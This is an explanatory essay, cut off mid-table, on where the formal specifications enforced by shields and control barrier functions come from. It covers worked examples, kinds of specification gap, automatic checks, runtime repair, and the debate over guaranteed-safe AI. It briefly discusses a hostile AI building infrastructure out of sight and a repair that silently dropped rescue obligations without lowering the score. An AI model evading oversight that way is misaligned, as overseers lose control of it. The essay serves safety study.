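# Where formal safety specifications come from: who writes the rules that runtime enforcement applies, and how reliable they are

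## What a runtime enforcer has to be told

Runtime enforcement keeps a machine or program within set limits while it runs. A separate component checks each action the controller chooses against a formal specification, and blocks or corrects any action that would break it before the action takes effect. A formal specification states which behaviours of the system are allowed, in a logical or mathematical language that leaves no room for interpretation. Engineers mostly use runtime enforcement when they cannot vouch for the controller itself. These are usually controllers produced by machine learning, because their inner workings are hard to analyse, while the component that checks their actions can be fairly simple.

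Runtime enforcement is appealing because it can guarantee mathematically that, if certain conditions hold, the system as a whole never breaks the specification, however bad the controller's proposals are. But it guarantees nothing beyond the specification, which someone has to write, infer from data or translate from ordinary language. Someone also has to describe the surroundings in which the specification should hold. Two well-studied kinds of enforcer show how much this involves: shields, which suit step-by-step choices such as opening or closing a valve, and control barrier functions, which suit continuous ones such as how hard to brake.

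### What a shield does at each step

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation of a specification. It is built from that specification and a model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

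At each step the agent receives the current state and proposes an action. The shield checks whether the specification could still be guaranteed after that action, whatever the environment does next. If so, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the shield substitutes an action that preserves the guarantee. In a second arrangement, the shield acts first and gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In both arrangements, the shield rules out an action only if it could lead to a violation of the specification.

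A shield has to act while safety can "still be guaranteed". Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. A filter that waited until the car broke the rule "never cross the edge" would be useless, because the car has to slow down long before that. So the shield must keep the car out of every state from which it can no longer avoid the fall, including states that look harmless.

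An algorithm works out these states in advance by treating the problem as a game. The environment picks the next observation, the system responds with an action, and the system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of all states from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever moves the environment makes among those the model allows. While the system runs, the shield only has to look up whether an action is certain to lead into that region.

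### Rules in temporal logic

The algorithm takes its rules as formulas, very often in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. LTL describes sequences of states. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false of a single state, such as "the pump is on". Logical connectives join them (¬ for not, ∧ for and, ∨ for or, → for if-then), and four operators specify when they hold (G for always, F for eventually, X for the next step and U for until).

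A standard exercise concerns a pump that drains a mine. The pump should run when the water is high, but running it in methane risks an explosion.

- G(highwater → X pump): whenever the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
- G(methane → X ¬pump): whenever there is methane, the pump is off at the next step.
- G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane): high water and methane never occur together.
- F ¬highwater: sooner or later the water is no longer high.
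- ¬pump U inspected: the pump stays off until an inspection has taken place, and the inspection does take place.

The first three formulas come from *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025). They look alike, but the first two are requirements on the controller, while the third is an environment assumption, a statement of what the surroundings can do. The enforcer's guarantee depends on this assumption. Without it, the two requirements could conflict, since high water and methane at the same moment would require the pump to be both on and off. Georgescu and colleagues adopt the assumption for simplicity, and it may not hold in a real mine.

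The fourth formula also differs from the first two in whether a breach can be seen in finite time. A breach of "whenever there is methane, the pump is off at the next step" happens at a definite moment, so a shield can block the step that would cause it. Logicians call such rules safety properties. "Sooner or later the water is no longer high" is a liveness property, and no finite stretch of time can show a breach of it because the water may still fall later. Most shields do not enforce liveness properties, but the one in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) does. It also accepts new rules while a simulated robot is moving. A person still supplies these rules by placing walls and target tiles on a map.

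LTL formulas count steps without specifying how long a step lasts. Signal temporal logic (STL) uses real-valued signals and explicit time bounds. If w is the depth of the water in metres and time runs in seconds, G[0,3600](w > 2 → F[0,300] w ≤ 2) means that whenever the water is above 2 metres during the next hour, it must return to 2 metres or less within 300 seconds. The STL formula includes the 2-metre threshold that the atomic proposition "highwater" left implicit, so whoever writes the formula has to choose it.

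### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues work through a complete case with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The energy use of its heater depends on the filling level in some unknown way, and the agent has to learn how to operate the inlet valve cheaply. Water leaves the tank at 0 to 1 litre per second. It enters at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and not at all while it is closed. The tank must neither run dry nor overflow, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new position for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the specification joins four formulas by "and":

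- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

In the third formula, "open ∧ X close" is true just before the valve closes. The rest of the formula requires the valve to stay closed for two more steps, or three seconds in all. The fourth formula applies the same rule to opening.

The shield sorts the water level into three bands (below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99), and only the middle band is safe. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, water arrives at the full 2 litres per second and nobody draws any off, so the level rises by 6 litres before the valve can close. The valve may therefore open only when the tank holds at most 99 − 6 = 93 litres. Once the valve closes, it stays closed for three seconds and up to 3 litres run out, so it may close only when the tank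 holds at least 1 + 3 = 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two limits.

A cruder filter that checked only the current state against the rules would let the valve open at 97 litres, because that breaks none of the four formulas. Two seconds later the tank could be overflowing. Closing the valve after one second is the only way to prevent this, but it breaks the fourth formula.

This calculation uses information from two sources. The 99 litres and the three seconds come from the rules, while the 2 litres per second and the possibility of zero outflow are claims about the plumbing. The limit depends equally on both. If the inlet delivered 3 litres per second, for example, the right limit would be 90 litres. Computing the shield takes little work by comparison. The game for the tank has 602 states, and Alshiekh and colleagues' program produced the shield in less than a second.

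### Control barrier functions

A valve has two positions, but a car can brake by any amount, and its state changes continuously. For systems like this, control engineers usually start from a safe set, the set of states in which the system has to stay. They mark it with a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. The function h counts as a control barrier function if in every state some available control input satisfies

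dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh, with κ a positive constant.

The inequality limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. Far inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly, but on the edge both h and the right-hand side are zero, so h may not fall further. With α(h) = κh, the inequality implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−κt), a bound that can shrink towards zero but never cross it. Ames and colleagues' main theorem shows more generally that if h has a non-zero gradient on the edge, any controller that obeys the inequality and varies smoothly enough (is Lipschitz continuous) keeps the system in the safe set, and steers it back if noise or modelling errors push it out. The enforcer therefore solves a small optimisation problem at every moment to find the input closest to the controller's proposal that satisfies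 the inequality.

Molnar, Orosz and Ames (2023), in *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control*, apply this to a car that follows another. Let D be the gap in metres, v the speed of the following car and w the speed of the car in front, both in metres per second. One of their safe sets requires a gap of 1 metre plus 1.67 seconds of travel, D ≥ 1 + 1.67v, which gives h = (D − 1)/1.67 − v. If u is the acceleration of the following car and one ignores drag, then dh/dt = (w − v)/1.67 − u. With α(h) = h, the inequality turns into a ceiling on the acceleration:

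u ≤ (w − v)/1.67 + h.

Suppose the following car is travelling at 15 m/s and the car in front at 10 m/s. At a gap of 40 metres, h is about 8.4 and the ceiling is 5.4 m/s², so any ordinary command passes. At 30 metres, the ceiling is −0.6 m/s², and the car has to brake gently. At 26.05 metres, h reaches zero and the ceiling is −3.0 m/s². The filter passes on the smaller of the ceiling and the cruise controller's command.

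The theorem does not determine which safe set to use. Molnar and colleagues list two others, one requiring a gap of 1 metre and the other requiring 1 metre plus 1.67 seconds at the closing speed, D ≥ 1 + 1.67(v − w). For the two cars above, the minimum gap is 1 metre under the first rule, 9.35 metres under the second and 26.05 metres under the rule in the worked example. Each can be rigorously guaranteed, but a passenger would probably not regard them as interchangeable. For the 1-metre rule, the engineer also has to add a condition on the closing speed before the filter can act, because acceleration changes the speed first and the gap only afterwards, so u does not appear in dh/dt.

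Some of the constants come from ordinary advice to drivers. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) uses the safe set D ≥ 1.8v, which comes from the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading in km/h. At 22 m/s, or 79.2 km/h, the minimum gap is 39.6 metres. In the first simulation, the car kept its distance but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration because the set-up put no limit on wheel force.

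Adding a braking limit changes the safe set, because a car that may only brake gently has to start braking sooner. It also requires an assumption about how hard the car in front can brake. Suppose a car travelling at 22 m/s, which may brake at no more than a quarter of gravitational acceleration, is following a car travelling at 10 m/s. Ignoring drag and reaction delays, the paper's formula gives a minimum gap of about 82 metres if the car in front can brake no harder than the follower, and about 92 metres if it can brake twice as hard. Both gaps are more than double the 40 metres or so given by the half-the-speedometer rule.

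### The inputs that people supply

The tank and the car need the same four things from people.

| Input | Shield for the water tank | Barrier function for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or safe set | Level from 1 to 99 litres; three seconds in each valve position | D ≥ 1 + 1.67v |
| Environment model and assumptions | Inflow 1 to 2 litres per second, outflow 0 to 1 | How gap and speeds change; braking limits of both cars, if braking is limited |
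| Grounding | Level reading in three bands; valve position | Measurements of D, v and w |
| Actions that pass through the enforcer | Open, close | Acceleration command |

Researchers complain most about having to supply the environment model. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the environment. The model can be quite coarse, as the tank example shows, but it has to include everything the real environment might do. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) considers the 1.8-second rule on a road of uncertain slope, a detail easily left out of a first model of car-following.

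Part of this can be automated. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), which uses a similar 100-litre tank as its example, describes a shield that learns its model from the system's observed behaviour, although the rules about the level and the valve still come from outside. Early in training, the shield has little data, so it often treats safe actions as unsafe and blocks exploration that the agent needs.

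Grounding means tying each atomic proposition to something the system can measure or log. "Methane" is only a symbol to the synthesis algorithm. Georgescu and colleagues ground their symbols with two functions. One assigns truth values for "highwater" and "methane" to every state of the environment, and the other translates every concrete action into "pump" or "not pump". The choice of rule also determines what the system has to measure. Molnar and colleagues' controller needs the acceleration of the car in front when it uses the safe set based on closing speed. Range sensors rarely supply that, so the two cars exchange it by radio.

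The list of actions gets less attention, perhaps because it is so short in textbook examples. The tank's shield filters the commands "open" and "close" but cannot stop a person from topping up the tank with a hose. The car-following filter checks acceleration but not steering. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* handles steering with a second barrier function for lane keeping, and leaves combining the two to future work.

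### What a 2026 tool automates

Software now does almost all of the mathematics. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields and connects them to Gymnasium, an interface that many reinforcement-learning programs share. For every state and action, the library calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions for which this probability exceeds a threshold. In the sample code, two short commands are enough to specify the risk of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps and set the threshold at 5 per cent.

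The user supplies the content of those commands, including a model of the environment written in PRISM, a modelling language that many reinforcement-learning practitioners do not know. The user also states the safety property and the threshold, and writes a translation function that does the grounding by mapping the agent's observations to states of the model. A shield that acts after the agent also needs a fallback function to choose a replacement when it blocks an action. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that writing the model remains a serious obstacle, and that deciding which details of the environment the model can leave out takes expertise.

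In one setting, the user doesn't have to supply two of these inputs. MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and roaming adversaries, comes with a program that generates the PRISM model from the definition of the world. The model and the world therefore match by construction, so the user needs no translation function either. This works because a grid world is software whose rules of movement another program can read, which isn't true of a water tank or a road.

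Even in a grid world, the user of a shielding library has to specify what the agent must avoid and how much risk is acceptable. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent to cross slippery tiles beside lava, using shields with risk thresholds of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Averaged over five runs, the agent fell in only a few times with either shield, while an agent without a shield kept falling in throughout training. The threshold the user chooses determines how far from the lava the shield keeps the agent.

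## Theory: what the guarantee covers when the specification has gaps

The mathematics behind a shield proves a conditional statement with five premises:

- the surroundings do only what the environment assumptions allow;
- each atomic proposition has the same truth value in the enforcer as in the world;
- every action that matters passes through the enforcer;
- the system starts inside the winning region;
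- the software that computes and runs the shield contains no errors.

If all five conditions hold, every run of the system satisfies the specification. A control barrier function gives much the same conditional guarantee, except that the system has to start in the safe set.

People usually want a system that does nothing they would object to. Satisfying the specification ensures this only if a sixth premise holds, that the people responsible would accept every run that satisfies the specification. No synthesis algorithm checks this premise, because the algorithm receives only the specification.

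Some of the premises sit inside constants, where they are easy to overlook. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use barrier functions to hold a learning robot to a given STL specification, which can include visits to a moving target. One of their examples is a drone that must return regularly to a charger on a moving vehicle. For a single visit, their barrier function is the time left minus the time the robot needs in the worst case:

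b = τ − (D + v·τ)/(u − d),

where τ is the time left, D the distance to the target, v the target's top speed, u the robot's top speed and d the strongest disturbance, such as wind. The robot may explore as long as b is positive. Suppose that u is 5 m/s, d is 1 m/s and v is 1 m/s. With 60 seconds left and 180 metres to go, b = 60 − 240/4 = 0, and the drone has to leave at once. It then arrives just in time, even against the wind and with the vehicle driving straight away from it. If the vehicle can really do 3 m/s, the drone ends up 120 metres short. The proof contains no mistake, but it only covers vehicles that keep to 1 m/s, and a person chose that number.

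A model can also be right most of the time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that proposes guarantees of this conditional form for AI systems in general, gives a simple bound for this case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably keeps to the specification in the model keeps to it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-second steps and an ε of one in 10,000, the bound for an hour of operation is only about 70 per cent.

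### Five kinds of specification gap

A specification gap is any difference between what the people responsible intend and what the enforced specification rules out. It helps to distinguish five kinds, because people find and fix them differently. The mine pump, which should run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, can illustrate all five.

| Gap | Example in the mine | Trace in the shield's log |
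|---|---|---|
| A rule is missing | No formula stops the pump when there is no water left, so it runs dry and burns out | None |
| A formula differs from the rule it should express | The rule is "off for three steps after methane", but the formula G(methane → X ¬pump) covers one step | None if the formula is too lax, blocked actions if it is too strict |
| An environment assumption is false | High water and methane occur together | Visible if something monitors the assumption |
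| A proposition is wrongly grounded | The methane sensor hangs near the floor, although methane is lighter than air and collects under the roof | None, because the log records "no methane" |
| An action bypasses the enforcer | A miner starts the pump with a manual switch | None, because the command never reaches the log |

Comparing each formula with the sentence it came from can find the one-step error, but not the missing rule about dry running, since there is no formula to compare. Testing the sensor with real gas finds the grounding error, which reading would not. Someone has to list every way of starting the pump to discover the manual switch.

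The right-hand column of the table is more worrying. Conformance, the share of runs in which no formal rule was broken, could be 100 per cent even in the mine with the burnt-out pump, the misplaced sensor and the manual switch.

### Why missing rules are silent

A missing rule never causes a shield to block an action that the complete specification would permit. To prove this, let φ be the conjunction of all the rules that people intended, and let ψ be the same conjunction with one rule left out. Every run that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, so a strategy that guarantees φ also guarantees ψ, and the winning region for φ lies inside the winning region for ψ. Any action that a shield for φ permits is certain to lead into the winning region for φ, and therefore into the one for ψ, so a shield for ψ permits it too.

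When all four formulas are enforced, the hot-water tank's valve may open at up to 93 litres. Without the formula that keeps an opened valve open, the valve can close again after one second, when 2 litres have flowed in, so the limit rises to 97. An agent may then open the valve at 95 litres, and the omission goes unnoticed until the valve wears out early.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for two safe sets, G and H. A shield that keeps the system in both sets permits only actions that the separate shields for G and H would both permit, and sometimes not all of those. In the paper's illustration, a system can reach a state where G permits only one of two moves and H permits only the other. The state itself breaks neither rule, but the combined shield has to keep the system out of it because either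 move from there would break one of them. If the specification omits H, the shield loses these precautionary blocks as well as the ones that come from H alone.

A low intervention rate can be misleading. In experiments by Georgescu and colleagues on a simulated mine pump, two shields each enforced only one of the two pump rules. One replaced the agent's action in 1 per cent of evaluation steps and the other in 40 per cent. Another shield, which enforced both rules wherever it could, also intervened in 40 per cent. Neither of the one-rule shields ever achieved the full task, but an operator who saw only the 1 per cent figure might well have concluded that the agent had learned to follow the rules.

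A rule that is too strict gets noticed because it blocks things people want. Operators complain, and someone looks at the formula. One would therefore expect most corrections over the years to loosen strict rules, while missing rules stay missing until there is an accident.

Forgetting an environment assumption has the opposite effect to forgetting a rule. It gives the environment more possible moves, which shrinks the winning region, so the shield blocks more or the algorithm finds no shield at all. Georgescu and colleagues ran into this when they required that high water always clear eventually. The synthesis failed because methane might stay forever and keep the pump off. They had to add the assumption that two consecutive methane-free steps keep recurring. Discovering this was useful, but the new assumption is a liveness property, so no finite log can refute it, and their monitor can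 only warn when the wait gets long.

### The tank with a stronger inflow

False assumptions differ from forgotten ones. Suppose the tank's shield is again built on the assumption that the open valve lets in at most 2 litres per second, but it actually lets in 3. The shield lets the valve open when the tank holds 93 litres and nobody is drawing water.

| Seconds after opening | Highest level possible in the model (litres) | Actual level (litres) |
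|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 93 |
| 1 | 95 | 96 |
| 2 | 97 | 99 |
| 3 | 99 | 102 |

The tank holds 100 litres, so if the valve stays open for the required three seconds, 2 litres overflow. The only error is in the figure for the inflow. All four formulas are exactly what the engineers wanted, and the shield's program is correct.

The shield has a small margin because it aims to keep the level at or below 99 litres, and the tank overflows at 100. The overflow starts once 93 + 3r reaches 100, which happens at an inflow r of about 2.33 litres per second. An error of up to a sixth in the inflow therefore causes no overflow. The margin is a by-product of sorting the level into three bands and was not chosen to absorb such errors.

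The fault can also stay hidden for a long time. If someone is drawing 1 litre per second at that moment, the level reaches only 99 litres. If the agent usually opens the valve at 60 litres, the fault has no effect. To expose it, a test would have to combine a nearly full tank, a strong inflow and closed taps.

A monitor that reads the level in litres could detect the problem after one second, because the model does not allow a rise of 3 litres. By then the system has left the winning region, which requires a level of 95 or less when the valve must stay open for two more seconds, so the theorem no longer covers what the shield does next. Closing the valve immediately would prevent the overflow but break the three-second rule. Most people would accept that, but the specification joins its four formulas with "and" and does not state that wearing out the valve is better than letting the tank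 overflow.

### What automatic checks can find

Engineers can run automatic checks on a specification before they build a shield from it. Rozier's *Specification* reviews these checks for LTL under the name "specification debugging".

A satisfiability check catches contradictions by looking for at least one run that satisfies the specification. If one engineer requires the tank always to hold more than 60 litres, so that there is enough hot water, and another requires it always to hold less than 50, to save energy, no run satisfies both. The check uses a model checker, a program that tests whether every run of a model satisfies a formula and prints a counterexample if one doesn't. The user gives it a model in which any sequence of states can happen, and the negation of the specification as the formula. A counterexample is then a run that satisfies the specification. In Rozier's own large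 comparison of tools for this check, those that represented states symbolically always gave the right answer, while every tool that listed states one by one made mistakes.

Non-triviality checking applies the same check to a formula's negation, to catch formulas that no behaviour could break. Someone who wants to say that a running pump will run again later might write G(pump → F pump). But F ("eventually") includes the present moment, so the formula is always true and a shield built from it would never block anything. The correct formula is G(pump → X F pump). Rozier recommends checking every formula, its negation, and the conjunction of all formulas for the same system.

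A vacuity check finds parts of a formula that make no difference to whether the system satisfies it. For example, if high water and methane never coincide in a model, the system satisfies the rule G((highwater ∧ methane) → X alarm) even if no alarm exists. A positive result is a reason to recheck the rule and the model, and in this example the error would be in the model. Some forms of the check need only the formulas, but Rozier warns that these miss many errors.

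Realizability is a stronger requirement than satisfiability. A specification is realizable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does within the assumptions. Without assumptions about the environment, the two pump rules are satisfiable, since many runs have no methane, but they are not realizable, because high water and methane may coincide. Checking realizability therefore finds conflicts that appear only in certain circumstances. For full LTL, the check's worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

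Coverage checks come closest to detecting omissions. They look for behaviours, or parts of the system, that no formula constrains. Researchers have proposed many definitions of coverage, based for instance on states, paths or the system's variables, and Rozier mentions successful industrial use on the requirements for an aircraft control system. If the model of the mine had a variable for a ventilation fan that appeared in no rule, a coverage check could flag it, and a person would then have to decide whether the fan needs a rule. The check could not flag a fan that was missing from the model.

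Even a specification that passes all five can be the reverse of what people want. Exchange "pump" and "¬pump" in the two rules for the mine:

- G(highwater → X ¬pump)
- G(methane → X pump)

A controller that obeys these formulas lets the mine flood and starts the pump when explosive gas is present. Yet if we assume that high water and methane never coincide, the reversed rules have the same logical form as the originals. They are equally satisfiable, non-trivial and realizable, and each rule matters as much as before. Any check that uses only the formulas and that assumption must therefore produce the same result for both versions. Adding the physics of pumping and a requirement that the water must eventually fall could distinguish them, but a person would then have written down another part of the intention, and the check would be comparing one formula with another.

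This limit applies to all such checks because they compare formulas with each other or with a model, not with what was intended. A formula drafted by a language model can pass every check and still be wrong. Rozier considers it largely an open question how engineers could tell when they have finished extracting specifications, or measure how complete a set of them is.

### Repairing a specification while the system runs

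Even a specification that was right at the start can go wrong when conditions change. Georgescu and colleagues let software repair the specification in this case. They write it in a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, which has the form

(assumptions about the environment) → (guarantees by the system).

Each side can contain conditions on the first state, rules that hold at every step, and conditions of the form GF p, which means that p is true infinitely often. This restriction reduces synthesis time from doubly exponential to polynomial.

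The formula is an implication from assumptions to guarantees, and an implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false. So once the environment breaks an assumption, the system satisfies the formula even if it breaks every guarantee.

The repair takes five steps:

1. A monitor watches for violations of the assumptions. When it finds one, it pauses normal operation and passes on the log of events that led up to it.
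2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what happened. It uses inductive logic programming, a method that derives logical rules from examples.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether the old guarantees are still realizable under the weaker assumptions.
4. If they are not, the tool produces a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees, and repeats this until the specification is realizable.
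5. The synthesis tool computes a new shield.

For the mine pump, the repair drops the assumption that high water and methane never coincide. One of the two pump rules then has to be weakened, and the repair weakens the high-water rule to G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump), so methane takes priority. Weakening the methane rule instead, so that the pump runs whenever the water is high even when methane is present, would resolve the conflict equally well, so logic alone doesn't settle the choice. Georgescu and colleagues justify it with knowledge about mines, assuming that pumping in methane is highly dangerous.

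The agents trained for 200,000 steps in a simulation where the assumption held, and were then evaluated in one where it could fail. They obeyed the target rules in every evaluation with the self-repairing shield, and in none with a fixed shield that let the agent's action through whenever the two rules conflicted. Two standard methods that train agents to respect constraints without a shield succeeded about 1 per cent of the time. Average reward was only slightly lower with the self-repairing shield (−765) than with the fixed shield (−747), while a fixed controller computed from the already repaired rules averaged −1,018.

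These success rates measure compliance with the repaired rules, so "perfect compliance" here means compliance with a weaker rule than the engineers originally wrote. In the simulation, water counts as high from 10 units, the strongest inflow is 2 units per step, and methane episodes last four steps on average. An average episode at full inflow therefore raises the water from 10 units to 18, the simulation's maximum, without breaking any rule. The comparison between methods is still fair, because no controller could prevent this except by pumping while methane is present.

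The second experiment used *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. The specification assumed that each step under water uses one unit of oxygen, but in the evaluation the rate doubled once the supply had fallen to 48 of 64 units. Shields computed from the old rate almost always failed, while the self-repairing shield kept the submarine supplied in every run by giving up part of the task. Going to the bottom and back takes 46 steps, but with the change of rate a full supply lasts at most 40 (16 at the old rate and 24 at the new). According to the repair log, the software deleted the obligations to rescue divers in two of the depth zones. Success depended only on oxygen, so leaving those divers behind did not lower the score.

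An engineer or domain expert writes the initial specification, and the software derives new rules from it and the log. Georgescu and colleagues prove that repaired assumptions and guarantees are equivalent to the old ones or weaker. The procedure can therefore relax what people wrote, but it can't add a guarantee that they forgot. It also seems to depend on the variables they defined. In *Seaquest*, the specification already had a variable for a faster rate, and the repair deleted an assumption that this variable would stay false. If a mine's specification has no symbol for an empty sump, the procedure will not add a rule against running the pumps dry.

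### Rules chosen from a prepared set

Corsi and colleagues deal with rules that become known only while the system runs. Their robot moves through unfamiliar terrain and detects obstacles only within a small square around it, so its specification changes with each new obstacle it detects. The designers provide a finite collection of basic safe sets in advance, one for each grid cell that might contain an obstacle, and the specification at any moment is a conjunction of some of these.

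The method computes one shield per cell beforehand, because even a coarse grid of 400 cells has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to compute a shield for each. While the robot is moving, the method keeps only the actions that all the shields it needs permit, then removes any action that could lead to a state with no permitted action left. Preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Updates took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. The simulated robot moves in steps of a tenth of a second, so a real one would probably have to stop and wait quite often.

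The shield must also protect the robot from obstacles it hasn't detected yet, so it treats everything beyond the visible square as an obstacle. If the next shield has no safe action from the robot's new position, the old shield remains active until a new one does. Corsi and colleagues prove that this method keeps the robot safe and always leaves it a permitted action. The proof assumes that all obstacles stand still, so it doesn't cover moving ones such as pedestrians.

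The sensor in this case supplies the new rule only by determining which cells to avoid. The designers had already decided that rules would take the form "stay out of this cell", so the robot will never discover at run time that it should slow down near a school or keep clear of a fire exit. In the demonstration by Anand and colleagues, the user who draws new rules on a map has more freedom, but has to be watching.

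### Can anyone specify harm in general?

One can at least hope to list the relevant rules for tanks and pumps. Dalrymple and colleagues have the much larger aim of giving AI systems a mathematical guarantee against harm. A verifier would derive this guarantee from a model of the world and a safety specification. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally as decided by collective deliberation.

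"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks approaches to writing a safety specification on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts). At level 3, which includes most shields, people write formulas by hand for a few properties that are easy to formalise. Level 4 keeps the logic but uses neural networks to recognise concepts that nobody can define. At level 5, an AI system writes the parts of the specification and humans audit all of them. At level 6, people write comprehensive specifications by hand, with great effort.

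Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that some safety properties are hard to specify. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because the effects of advice depend on many facts about the person who follows it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way of reading beliefs out of a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, so people will sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using simpler proxies for such concepts, or several specifications at once.

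Level 4 seems to move the problem rather than solve it. With a neural network that recognises harm, the whole specification could be G ¬harm, which is short, unambiguous and probably what everyone wants. But all the difficulty is now in grounding a single proposition. The system can cause any harm the network fails to recognise and still conform to the specification.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, criticises the world model more than the specification. Formal proofs work on complete systems of symbolic rules, and Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack such systems. Dickson adds that even if they had them, engineers could hardly collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar argument about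 proposals that involve biology, estimating that they are something like a thousand years of microbiology beyond the state of the art. The talk supports formally verified software tools but argues that they cannot replace other work on AI safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. Their first answer is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. For human behaviour, they suggest a model that allows a set of possible actions without predicting which one a person will take. Shields already treat their environment this way, which makes them conservative, because the system must be safe against every action in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate models are possible. That may be true, but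 people would have to be able to audit the model, and they accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict. Their last answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to Dickson, but it helps less with the specification, where the problem is what nobody thought to write down.

The discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* addresses that problem more directly. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that the known laws of physics already cover everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify arbitrary ones. His claim about physics led to a long argument over whether anyone could predict from first principles how water freezes. That argument probably matters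 less than either side thought, because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that a perfect physical theory would not by itself reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans.

A commenter who favours formally verified software raised a harder problem, which is how to specify that a program does no damage to other systems. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, and could in principle prove that it always does what it should, even under attack. But a database server somewhere on the internet may have an undiscovered bug that a particular sequence of ordinary requests would trigger. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover every way the program could affect any other system. Forbidding all outside effects would prevent the damage but make the program useless. Better theorem provers do not help, because nobody knows what formula to prove.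 The commenter added that biology would be much harder, since one can at least analyse a database server's software exactly.

Omohundro answered a related question by narrowing the claim. He wants to protect infrastructure by proving that attackers of a specified kind cannot, for example, extract a cryptographic key. Another participant pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of sight, and Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem.

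In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not merely practical. He bases this partly on a proof, in ongoing work, that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. This result alone does not rule out useful verification, since realizability for LTL is harder in the worst case and engineers still solve useful examples. The database objection is more serious because it would hold even if proofs required no computation.

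The two sides disagree less about specifications than the titles suggest. Nobody in the exchange doubts that one can specify that a key must stay secret or that two motors must never work against each other, and nobody has produced a formula for harm in general. They still dispute how much safety a large number of narrow rules can provide. That depends on how many harms the rules leave out, which no one can learn from the enforcer's log.

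## Case records: specifications written by engineers and researchers

Some people who write formal rules have recorded how they did it and how long it took, and others have checked existing rules for mistakes. Few of these records concern shields, and most come from aerospace, road traffic and distributed software, where someone also has to turn what people want into formulas.

### Hours of preparation in aerospace

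Rozier describes two studies she took part in, both of an automated air traffic control system. In the first, the team spent over 100 person-hours preparing the inputs, and the model checker then ran for less than 10 hours. The second study compared many possible designs for a more complex version of the system. Preparing its inputs took over 1,000 person-hours and produced 1,620 pairs, each made up of a model and a set of specifications. Checking a pair took about 5 minutes on average, or about 135 hours for all of them. Including the inputs for validation and fault analysis, preparation took over 2,000 person-hours.

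These figures cover both models and specifications, and Rozier does not separate them. Anyone who builds a shield needs both, so the combined figure is the relevant one. Preparation in the larger study averaged well under an hour per pair, presumably because the team could reuse most of its models and formulas across designs.

Formal specifications are hard to write partly because of the source material. According to Rozier, some critical systems at NASA never get what a logician would call a set of requirements, and others get one only when testing starts. When documents exist early, a single sentence may mix how the system is built, how it should behave and why it satisfies some regulation.

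Rozier lists six ways to obtain specifications.

| Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
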